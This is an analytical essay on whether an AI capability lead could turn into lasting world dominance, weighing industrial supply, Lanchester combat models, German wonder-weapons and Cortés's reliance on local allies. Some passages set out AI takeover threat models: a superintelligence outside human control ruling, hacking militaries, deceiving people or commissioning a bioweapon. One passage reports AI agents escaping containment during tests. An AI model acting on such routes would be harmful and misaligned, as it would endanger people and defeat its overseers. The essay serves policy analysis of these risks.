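# Whether a capability lead becomes lasting dominance without a supporting industrial base

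## What a decisive advantage is and what it rests on

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. Writers on artificial intelligence have since associated it with the prediction that the first state or company with very advanced AI, or the AI itself, could overpower all its rivals and then keep them from catching up.

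The prediction starts from a capability lead, meaning technology, or skill in using it, that rivals do not yet have. Capability leads are common in history, and some preceded very large conquests. But no actor has yet dominated the whole world, and many that were far ahead of their neighbours in technology still depended on other people for food, fuel, spare parts, soldiers or obedience. Whether a lead can become lasting dominance under those conditions depends on production and politics as much as on invention.

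### Defining the term

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The "other" advantages could include money, soldiers, allies and factories. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, what counts as decisive depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The entry also says that domination may require much more than threatening destruction, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from present and future attacks.

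*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and, more demandingly, sustain that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that AI could confer such an advantage at all. They add that rivals might expect an American advantage to last only until they caught up or found strengths outside AI.

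Several lesser achievements are easy to confuse with a decisive advantage. A battlefield victory destroys or scatters an army, but the defeated government may survive. A temporary lead lets its holder pressure rivals only until they can counter it. A state with a few dozen nuclear warheads can devastate cities on another continent without being able to make anyone there pay taxes or follow orders. A weaker state can use the same destructive power to resist domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on how far technologically powerful states can impose their preferences on less advanced adversaries. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a parallel term, decisive economic advantage, for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up.

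### The claim as its proponents make it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the strongest versions of the claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work people do, to lead within a few years at most to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. This would happen through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, which then do the research even faster. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

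The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* illustrates a decisive advantage with the Gulf War of 1991, which it treats as a contest between armies 20 to 30 years apart in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By the chapter's figures, the American-led coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The chapter argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid. It predicts that the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

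The Gulf War is good evidence that a moderate technological gap can decide a battle between large armies. It does little to show that such a gap leads to dominance, since Saddam Hussein's government survived the defeat and ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner's other comparison is to the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* he cites Hernán Cortés, who took the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, and Francisco Pizarro, who took the Inca empire with about 300. He also cites the roughly 1,000 Portuguese who, in his account, conquered the Indian Ocean. He credits the Old World's technological edge, but also an advantage in "strategic and diplomatic cunning". The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has built a longer argument on the same parallel. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also draw it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they suggest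 that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as outmatched as the Aztecs were by Cortés. They call the extreme outcome a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", a superiority that stops short of overcoming nuclear weapons. Their comparison assumes sole possession, so it no longer applies once a second state has superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hedges more. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argues that if China cannot get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies alone will have the most powerful AI for a time. Because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He calls this a possibility and says it is unclear whether such a world would last. If China does get the chips, he expects parity in AI to favour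 China, because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base.

Anthropic's more recent position is still that a lead could compound, but it treats the outcome as less final. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) puts the attainable American lead at 12 to 24 months. The lead might compound through compute, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI systems. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and better models then help to build their successors. But *2028* also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, and it grants that China could overcome a deficit in AI by putting near-frontier systems to use faster and more widely. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends, because it competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

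### The assumptions behind it

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" think the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply. Those of the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to advance as fast and become as powerful, but think people will lose control of it. Those of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to automate some or most human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

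Comparing the camps shows what someone must accept to believe in dominance. Superintelligence must be possible, and near enough to matter. Automated AI research must widen even a small lead until nobody can close it. The leader must be able to turn better AI into enough military superiority to disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. The AI's operators must also keep it under control, which is the point on which the extinction camp disagrees. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, adds the assumption that the leader can maintain its lead indefinitely past a certain point.

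Amadori and colleagues list an explosion in production capacity among the things that advanced AI would make possible, along with bioweapons and drone swarms. Believers in the doctrine thus expect much of the winner's industrial strength to come from its AI. Earlier powers, by contrast, generally needed workshops, ships and mines before they could use a new technology on a large scale.

Some formal work takes the whole chain as given. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0. Here V is the value of winning, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt. Solving for V gives

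V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

As π falls towards zero, the prize needed to justify a strike grows without limit, so both sides wait. Nothing similar restrains them in the AGI race, because the model assumes that the leader's AGI brings "absolute domination" of the second mover, whose payoff is about zero. The conclusion that waiting provides no safety follows from this assumption, so the model cannot count as evidence that the assumption is true.

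### From a lead to dominance

Between having better technology and dominating others lie several separate tasks:

1. A lead: the actor has technology or skill that its rivals lack.
2. A usable force or output: the actor turns its knowledge into enough weapons, machines, software or goods to change what rivals can do.
3. Supply and repair: the actor keeps all of this working for as long as it needs it.
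4. Control of people and territory: the actor gets others to obey, work and pay after it has won.
5. Staying ahead: the actor does all this before rivals acquire the same technology, and goes on doing it afterwards.

Turning a capability lead into a usable force can take years. American shipbuilders formally began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses this example to show how slowly a defender could adapt its deterrent to a sudden breakthrough. A leader that needed new ships would also have to wait for shipyards. Software is much faster to field. Anthropic expects a government to need only weeks to field a new AI capability for targeting or for finding software flaws.

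An actor depends on an industrial base, which is the factories, energy, materials, transport and skilled workers that make, supply and repair what it uses. A supply chain is the sequence of firms and processes that turns raw material into a finished product. A step in the chain is a chokepoint if only a few suppliers control it and any one of them can stop the rest of the chain. Fighting and ordinary use cause attrition, the gradual loss of people and equipment, so the actor keeps needing replacements after the first delivery.

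Aschenbrenner's answer is an industrial explosion, very fast growth of physical output once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. He pictures self-replicating robot factories covering the Nevada desert and economic growth of 30 percent a year or more. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects that the factories need materials, that something has to mine and transport them, and that the robots that might do this have to be built in the factories. Industrial economies have always used their products to make more products, so this circularity is not a contradiction, but someone has to start the process with the mines, ports and workers that already exist. Aschenbrenner concedes a delay of perhaps a few years, partly to build the first robots before robots can build factories. During those years the leader would still depend on its present suppliers.

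To control people and territory, an outside power has traditionally needed local people to obey it and to supply soldiers, labour, food, information and taxes. Here too, proponents expect AI to replace what rulers used to get from others. Anthropic observes that the need for human enforcers has limited the reach of authoritarian governments, and warns that powerful AI may remove that need. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police, perfectly obedient to one leader.

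To stay ahead, a leader must outpace diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by purchase, copying, spying or independent invention. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished AI system, and then start its own intelligence explosion. He also thought China might outbuild the United States, because in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole American grid has. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that other analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. It also cites sceptics who think even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

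A leader's chance of completing the whole path is the product of its chances at each task, given success at the earlier ones. If it had an 80 percent chance at each of the four tasks that follow the lead, it would reach lasting dominance about 41 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure is illustrative, and a sufficiently capable AI might raise the chances at all four tasks at once. It might also change the order of the tasks. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences could shut down opposing militaries by hacking, before anyone had built a robot army. The leader would then face the problems of supply and control after disarming its rivals.

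### Who could hold the lead

A state has land, armed forces, tax revenue and the legal power to direct factories, but it may not have the best AI. In the United States, private companies build the leading systems and the government buys from them. Patell and Guest mention military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and they think the government and the companies may become more closely intertwined. The chips come partly from abroad. Anthropic attributes the American lead to a group of firms that includes TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. A state is also not a single actor. Amadori and colleagues describe the danger of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI turns it against the government that nominally owns it.

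An AI company has models, specialist staff, money and customers. It usually buys its chips from other firms, and it needs electricity, building permits and the protection of the law. It has no army, and the government of the country where its data centres are can regulate it or take it over. To dominate the world, the company would have to win that government's support or overpower it. Rivals abroad may not distinguish between the company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that when Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, they treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

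An AI system acting for itself would begin with the least industrial support. It would have its own abilities and could copy itself, but other parties would own the computers it ran on, the power stations that supplied them and every factory that could replace a failed part. Rendall and colleagues nonetheless take seriously the possibility that a superintelligence beyond human control could become the ruling power instead of the state that hoped to rule through it. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligences might act without robots by hacking military systems and elections, persuading generals and voters, outcompeting whole countries economically, or designing a bioweapon and paying a person in bitcoin to make it. Several of these methods rely on people to supply what the AI lacks, so an AI system would need local cooperation at least as much as Cortés did, whether it bought that help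 or obtained it by deceit.

### What historical cases can show

A historical case can show that something is possible. If a few hundred men brought down an empire of millions, then small numbers alone do not rule out conquest. Comparing several cases, including failures, can also show which conditions tended to accompany success, such as allies, money or a secure route home.

Historical cases cannot show how likely the same outcome is with a new technology. Writers tend to pick the most spectacular conquests and leave out the expeditions that starved or turned back, and even a fair sample would contain few cases that closely resemble one another. AI may also differ in kind from earlier technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the nuclear precedent, notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout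 the economy. This matters for supply because an AI system that could run mines, smelters and assembly lines could in principle replace its own parts, unlike a musket. Past failures caused by a lack of spares, fuel or willing workers are therefore evidence against AI-led dominance only to the extent that AI still needs those things from somebody else.

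## Better weapons against greater numbers

An actor with a new weapon usually starts with few copies of it, while its rivals have many older weapons. How much better the new weapon must be to offset their numbers can be partly calculated. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed equations for this during the First World War, and M. Osipov independently developed similar ones in Russia. Analysts still widely use Lanchester's "square law" as the default estimate of losses in large modern battles, according to Stymfal's (2022) thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School.

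### The square law

Suppose a Red army has R units left and a Green army has G. Each Red unit destroys r Green units a day, and each Green unit destroys g Red units a day. The numbers r and g stand for quality, which covers both the weapons and the skill of the people using them. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, starts from two equations for the rate at which each army shrinks:

dR/dt = −gG

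dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dR/dG = gG / rR

Cross-multiplying gives rR dR = gG dG, and integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

The left-hand side stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, R cannot reach zero and Red must win, and if it is negative, Green must win. An army's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger army fires more shots and loses a smaller share of its force to each enemy shot.

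If Red has three times Green's numbers, the two strengths are equal when r(3G)² = gG², which gives g = 9r. Green needs weapons nine times as effective as Red's to match Red's strength. If Red has five times Green's numbers, Green needs weapons 25 times as effective.

### Adding replacements

These equations describe armies that receive no reinforcements, though MacKay points out that they are easy to add. If Red's factories deliver s new units a day, the first equation becomes

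dR/dt = −gG + s

and the same steps as before lead to

rR² − g(G − s/g)² = constant

The term s/g is the number of Green units that must fight every day just to destroy that day's deliveries. Only the remaining Green units wear the Red army down. Green wins if √g(G − s/g) is greater than √r R at the start, which is the same as saying

gG² > r(R + sT)², where T = 1/√(rg)

In effect, Red begins the battle with T days of extra production already in the field. The more slowly the two sides destroy each other, the longer T is. Any production by Green counts in the same way. In a slow war, where T days of output far exceeds the opening stocks, the square law applies to production rates, so a side that produces a third as much needs weapons nine times as effective.

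A hypothetical battle shows how small a change can alter the result. Green has 100 units and Red has 300. Each Green unit destroys one Red unit every ten days, while each Red unit destroys one Green unit every hundred days, so Green's weapons are ten times as effective. Without replacements, Green's strength is 1,000 and Red's is 900. Under the full solution over time, given in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (Liang and Zhong, 2025), Green destroys the last Red unit on day 58 and has 32 units left.

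If Red receives one new unit a day, a third of one percent of its original force, the result changes. T is about 32 days, so Red's effective numbers rise to 332 and its strength to about 1,100. Green loses its last unit on day 68, when Red still has 100. Green would have needed weapons about eleven times as effective as Red's to win.

### How well the law fits real battles

The square law holds only if every unit is in range, can aim, and can switch targets as soon as its current one is destroyed. Quality must also stay constant, and both sides must fight until one has no units left. When soldiers fight hand to hand, or gunners fire blindly into an area, strength rises in proportion to numbers instead of their square. A side facing three times its numbers then needs weapons only three times as effective.

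MacKay describes another exception, which suits a technological leader better. A small force with far superior weapons may have so many targets that the larger side cannot bring all its units to bear. The early fighting then follows the proportional rule, under which numbers matter less. MacKay adds that the aimed-fire equations apply again later in the battle, and that the smaller side may still lose.

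The basic equations also leave out chance. They give the same winner every time, but weather, misjudgement, equipment failure and luck often decide real battles. Liang and Zhong add random fluctuations to the square law to calculate each side's probability of victory. They find that it depends mainly on the relative effectiveness of the two forces and on how many losses each will tolerate.

The historical record gives the law mixed support. The strongest evidence for it comes from Iwo Jima, a small Pacific island that American marines took from Japan in 1945. J. H. Engel compared calculated and actual American casualties there in 1954 and found a reasonable fit, according to the Dupuy Institute (2018), which studies historical combat data. *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* reports that the equations still fitted closely after later researchers corrected Engel's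 data.

Lanchester's equations fit larger campaigns less well. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole German offensive of 1944–45 and found that neither the square law nor the proportional law matched. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, searched for the parameter values that best fit daily records from the two battles. MacKay says the best-fitting values vary so much across such studies that the equations are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

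One analysis he cites, covering many battles, implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of about 0.7. A side facing three times its numbers would then need weapons only 2.2 times as effective to be evenly matched. The Dupuy Institute separately compared 628 engagements and found that the link between force ratios and losses was much the same in 1600–1900 as in 1904–1991. This is evidence against Lanchester's view that modern firearms had made numbers count for more.

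The ninefold requirement is therefore more of a demanding case than a constant of warfare. The point about replacements doesn't depend on the exponent relating an army's strength to its numbers, because new units add strength whatever the exponent is, and the enemy has to use time and weapons to destroy them.

### Germany's advanced weapons, 1943–45

Germany lost the Second World War even though, late in the war, it fielded several weapons that its enemies could not match one for one. Low output was only part of the reason.

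The clearest evidence on output comes from tanks. A Hoover Institution essay puts German losses at the 1943 Battle of Kursk at 1,612 armoured vehicles and Soviet losses at over 6,000. The Soviet Union lost nearly four vehicles for each German one and still won. The essay attributes this to production, comparing 24,000 Soviet T-34 tanks built in 1943 with 1,800 German Panthers. Soviet factories actually built about 16,000 T-34s that year, and the essay's figure is closer to the total for all Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns. Germany also built other types, so the overall ratio of Soviet to German production was nearer two to one.

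The Tiger, a 57-tonne heavy tank, was a more extreme case. Germany built about 1,350 of the first version and fewer than 500 of the second, while the Soviet Union and the United States together built roughly 100,000 T-34s and Shermans, their standard medium tanks. Readiness was a smaller problem than the Tiger's reputation suggests. On average, about two thirds of the Tigers at the front were in working order in 1944, about the same share as for lighter German tanks. In the retreats of 1944–45, crews also blew up or abandoned many Tigers that had broken down or run out of fuel. But even if every Tiger had stayed in action, there would have been more than fifty Allied medium tanks for each one. The main problem was low output, which resulted from choosing a large and expensive design.

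*The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a ScienceBlog summary of a RAND study, estimates that the Me 262, the first jet fighter in operational service, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under Lanchester's square law, a ninefold advantage in lethality offsets a threefold disadvantage in numbers, so each jet was worth three Mustangs. Germany built about 1,400 of the jets, which would have equalled 4,200 Mustangs and posed a serious threat if they had all flown at once. But no more than about 200 were in service at any time, equal to 600 Mustangs, or about the escort for one large American raid.

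Several causes account for the gap between 1,400 and 200:

- Engines: Germany was short of nickel and chromium for heat-resistant alloys, and the engines often lasted only 10 to 25 hours.
- Bombing: Allied aircraft destroyed jets on the ground and cut the railways that carried parts and finished aircraft.
- Fuel: the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official post-war inquiry, found that synthetic aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. The jets burned a cheaper fuel, so this hurt them mainly by cutting pilot training.
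- Pilots: by 1944 new German pilots had little more than 100 hours of flying, while new American and British pilots had over 300.

Late decisions also caused delays. The Me 262 first flew on jet power in July 1942 but did not enter combat until the summer of 1944. Hitler's demand that it serve as a bomber caused some of the delay, but the engine was not ready for mass production until 1944 in any case. Germany built about 40,000 aircraft in 1944, more than in any earlier year of the war, but lacked the fuel and trained crews to use them. The United States built about 96,000 that year.

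On 18 March 1945, 37 Me 262s attacked a raid of more than 1,200 American bombers and 600 escort fighters. They shot down about a dozen aircraft and lost three, but the raid continued. Although the exchange ratio was four to one in Germany's favour, the Americans lost only about one bomber in a hundred.

The V-2 ballistic missile shows the effect of low output most clearly, because the Allies could not shoot it down. Germany launched about 3,000 from September 1944, each with a warhead of about one tonne. In October 1944, the Royal Air Force dropped nearly three times the combined weight of those warheads in bombs on Duisburg within 24 hours. The V-2 was also too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, so a few thousand could not stop an army or close a port.

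### RAND on quantity and quality

Zachary Burdette and six co-authors at RAND apply the same arithmetic to AI in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). They divide warfare into contests of quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They suggest that the American military use AI to support "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

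They model the first contest with the square law. As ScienceBlog describes the example, one air force has 300 autonomous fighters that kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, and the other has 950 simpler drones. The strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500. In the model, the drones win with about 300 still flying.

In earlier wars, the side that relied on mass often had to spend more in total to overcome better weapons. The RAND paper argues that AI can reverse this, because an aircraft without a crew needs no life support, ejection seat or pilot training. It estimates that a Chinese J-20, a modern crewed fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. A fleet of 950 such drones would therefore cost as much as 202 J-20s, a third less than the fleet of 300 J-20s it would defeat. If one air force bought drones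 and another spent the same amount on J-20s, they would be evenly matched only if each J-20 were 4.7², or about 22, times as lethal as a drone.

The example has the same weaknesses as the square law. It assumes that all 950 drones can reach the battle and shoot, although cheap aircraft often have short range and need airfields close to the enemy. It also assumes that both fleets exist from the start, so it accounts for purchasing power but not for the time factories need to build them.

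The result also depends on the ninefold figure. The RAND paper treats the Me 262's advantage as roughly the most that any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent, a judgement based on history. Against weaker opponents the gap can be much larger. In the Gulf War, by Aschenbrenner's figures, Iraq lost nearly 100 tanks for each coalition tank lost. If superintelligence left every rival as outmatched as Iraq was, the ninefold limit would not apply.

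The RAND paper predicts that AI will help forces hide more than it helps their enemies find them. It describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. It also argues that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to solve every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it may sound, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and a good approximation may be enough to aim a missile. The paper's stronger argument is that no intelligence can analyse information it does not have.

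They expect less change in command, because local units will still know things that headquarters does not. They think defenders may gain most in cyber conflict if AI helps programmers write software with fewer flaws, though the AI systems will also become targets.

### Why an army with AGI would still need resupply

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion without a model. Weisiger considers separately what an army would gain from better decisions and from faster ones.

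Better decisions have limits because opponents avoid being predictable. If an attacker chooses between two equally good routes by tossing a coin, a defender who can guard only one will guess wrong half the time, however intelligent it is. Weisiger's example is the German defeat of France in 1940. The plan depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come, and they could have surrounded the attacking army if they had reacted sooner. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best available gamble, but the plan could still have failed. Against dispersed and well-prepared defences, an AGI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

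Speed could bring larger gains, for instance by letting drone swarms overwhelm local defences. Weisiger replies that a successful weapon becomes the enemy's main target. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. Well-armed opponents have so much firepower that no system survives for long, so an army using AGI would need a constant flow of new equipment, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do. In Lanchester's terms, countermeasures lower g again, and heavy losses make each side's production matter more.

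Weisiger expects AGI to do best in cyber operations but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, partly because it could not reliably reach computers with no network connection. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that several leading AI companies later disclosed, in summer 2026, that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. The disclosures make AI agents look harder to contain, but they do not show that an agent can reach a computer with no network connection.

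His argument is strongest for wars between advanced militaries. He accepts that AI would widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones. He also assumes that production continues at its present pace, so his argument would weaken if AI could speed up manufacturing as much as combat.

### Use and production in current wars

Ukraine's figures fit Weisiger's account. In December 2025, DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, reported that Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day and that about 500 domestic manufacturers were making up to 200,000 FPV drones a month. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, often straight into the target. At 9,000 a day, 200,000 drones would last about 22 days. The comparison is rough because the daily figure may include other types of drone, some of which return and fly again. Still, a force that uses drones at this rate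 cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

Armies hold large stocks of expensive missiles but replace them slowly. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the United States and its partners, despite their technological superiority, quickly used up years of accumulated high-end munitions in the 2026 Iran war and will need years to replace them.

The replacement rate would matter more in a war between the United States and China. Peter Layton, a defence researcher at the Griffith Asia Institute in Australia, draws on a RAND study of the lessons China takes from the war in Ukraine. He describes a long war in which American industry cannot replace losses quickly and the American technological lead shrinks as the fighting goes on.

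### Winning before stocks run out

A leader with much better planning or targeting might avoid these limits by winning quickly. Clark, Crone and Patt argue in *The Quick and the Dead* that a force which adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better firepower and equipment. Lanchester's equations are consistent with a quick victory in several circumstances.

The first is very fast fighting. If both armies in the made-up battle destroyed each other ten times as fast, T would fall from 32 days to about three. Red's daily replacements would hardly matter, and Green would win in six days. AI that shortened the time between finding a target and hitting it would have this effect if Green already had enough weapons and ammunition to finish the battle.

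With good planning, a side can also divide the enemy. MacKay shows that if Green fights Red's army in N equal parts, one after another, Red's total strength falls to 1/N. With equal weapons, a side facing three times its numbers could win by splitting the enemy into ten parts and meeting each with its whole force. This would have the same effect as a ninefold advantage in weapons. The difficulty is keeping the remaining parts out of each fight.

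Green would also narrowly win the made-up battle if it could halve Red's deliveries by hitting factories, railways or fuel. The Allied campaign against German fuel had a similar effect on supply, but it took months and a very large bomber force.

A smaller force with better weapons can also win through missile warfare, because it can end in one exchange. An article from the US Army War College pairs Lanchester's laws with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a naval analyst, in which defenders shoot down some missiles and only the rest do damage. Suppose 10 ships attack 30, each defending ship can stop two missiles, and one hit sinks a ship. If each attacker fires six accurate missiles, the defenders stop all 60. If each fires nine, 30 get through and, with perfect allocation, sink the whole fleet. A moderate improvement in missiles or targeting can therefore take an attack from sinking no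 ships to sinking all of them, which makes the first salvo very valuable. The extreme case would be a strike that disarmed a whole country.

Superior weapons can also weaken an enemy without destroying anything. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank, calls this "virtual attrition". An air force that has to fly longer routes or keep planes back for defence gets less from each plane, which lowers r in Lanchester's terms.

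Better targeting saves ammunition, but only until every missile destroys its target. If one missile in four does so, 1,000 missiles destroy 250 targets, and perfect targeting raises that to 1,000. An enemy with several thousand cheap drones and decoys would still have most of them left, and the leader would have no missiles. To do better, the leader has to find targets that the enemy has left exposed and whose loss disables many others, such as command posts, bridges or power stations.

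The German campaign of 1940 came close to meeting these conditions. Germany had no overall superiority in tanks, but it cut the Allied armies in two and defeated France in six weeks, before French and British factories could affect the result. But Britain stayed in the war, and within two years Germany was also fighting the Soviet Union and the United States, whose factories it could not reach in time.

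## Local allies in the conquest of Mexico and Peru

An invader short of soldiers and supplies can sometimes get both from the people it is invading. Spanish adventurers did this in Mexico from 1519 and in Peru from 1532, and a few hundred of them gained control of empires of millions. Their experience shows that a small force with a capability lead may need local help as well as its technology.

### The argument from the conquistadors

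Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues against the view that an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. He attributes this view to the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he summarises it, the actor must either start as strong as a major state or grow much faster than everyone else for a time, and the second route is unlikely if many actors share in rapid AI progress.

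Kokotajlo's counterexamples are Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three faced much larger armies, knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled with other Europeans. Kokotajlo thinks their technology was better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly better. Like Aschenbrenner, he credits the conquerors' cunning, which he attributes to Spain and Portugal's decades of experience conquering islands and ports. He infers that an AI only somewhat more capable than its rivals might take over in a similar way.

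Kokotajlo is not a historian and based the post on Wikipedia articles, though he later read several books and says they supported his account. The cases support his main point, because none of the three men began with more power than the people he defeated. But he also writes that the conquerors got little support from home and that Cortés had no resupply, and Cortés's own letters contradict the second claim.

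### How Cortés supplied his army

The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities led by Tenochtitlan, a city of 150,000 to 200,000 people on an island in a lake. According to Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, the empire left local governments in place, collected tribute from them and relied on fear of its army to keep them obedient. This required few resources, but it gave subject towns little reason to stay loyal if the army looked beatable. Tlaxcala, an independent state about 100 kilometres to the east, had fought the Aztecs for decades but had too few warriors to defeat them unless their subjects changed sides.

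Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. He fought the Tlaxcalans, made an alliance with them, entered Tenochtitlan as a guest and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. In 1520 the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, paid for an expedition under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Narváez's force was at least twice as large as Cortés's, but Cortés surprised him and took most of his men into his own army. They were one of the largest reinforcements Cortés received.

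The Spaniards still could not hold Tenochtitlan. While Cortés was away, the men he had left there massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the inhabitants rose against them. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night, losing hundreds of men and their cannon, and survived because Tlaxcala took them in.

Cortés counted his troops in December 1520 at Tlaxcala, and again on 28 April 1521, shortly before he besieged Tenochtitlan. Both counts come from his third letter to Emperor Charles V. The December figures are from the translation in *Letters of Cortes* (1908), and the April figures are from an extract in Fitch's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (2004).

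| | December 1520 | April 1521 |
|---|---|---|
| Horsemen | 40 | 86 |
| Crossbowmen and musketeers | 80 | 118 |
| Other foot soldiers | 470 | over 700 |
| Cannon | 8 or 9 | 18 |
| Gunpowder | "very little" | ten hundredweight |

In four months the number of Spaniards rose by about half, and the number of horses and cannon doubled. Ships brought men, horses and powder to Veracruz, the port the Spaniards had founded. Cortés had sent money to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola to buy some of this help. About 120 other men came by chance, on a ship belonging to the deputy governor of Jamaica, whose own expedition further up the coast had failed. Storms sank ships that Cortés was about to send for supplies. His supply line was thin and irregular, but he cared enough about it to send 220 men to secure the road from Veracruz.

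The Spaniards later made gunpowder in Mexico, but probably not in time for the siege. *The First Mountain Ascent in North America* (Bonney, 1941) describes how Francisco Montaño and a companion went down into the crater of the volcano Popocatépetl on a rope, thirteen times between them, and brought out about 300 pounds of sulphur. Gunpowder of the period was roughly a tenth to a seventh sulphur, so this was enough for at least 2,000 pounds, or about twice what Cortés had in April 1521. But the climbers were welcomed back at Coyoacán, where Cortés lived after the city fell, which suggests that the siege was already over. In 1524 he was still asking Spain to send sulphur, because collecting it from the crater was so dangerous.

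### Boats, labour and warriors

Cortés told the Tlaxcalan leaders that he could not capture an island city without boats. His carpenters built thirteen brigantines, small vessels with sails and oars that could each carry a cannon. The iron, nails, sails and rigging came from Veracruz, much of it taken from the ships he had arrived in. The Tlaxcalans supported the workmen and then carried the boats in pieces across the mountains to Texcoco, near the lake. By Cortés's count, more than 8,000 local people a day worked there for fifty days to dig a canal twelve feet deep from the assembly site to the water. That is more than 400,000 days of labour, which would have taken his 900 or so Spaniards well over a year even if they had done nothing else.

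Local allies also did much of the fighting. In April 1521, Cortés marched around the lakes with 330 Spaniards and more than 20,000 warriors from Texcoco, and over 40,000 others joined on the way. Deep ravines protected the town of Cuernavaca, and Cortés thought he could not have stormed it with ten times his numbers, but a Tlaxcalan found a way across and the defenders fled. Bernal Díaz, a soldier in the army, wrote that the men of Tlaxcala and Chalco won another battle that spring while the Spaniards were looting.

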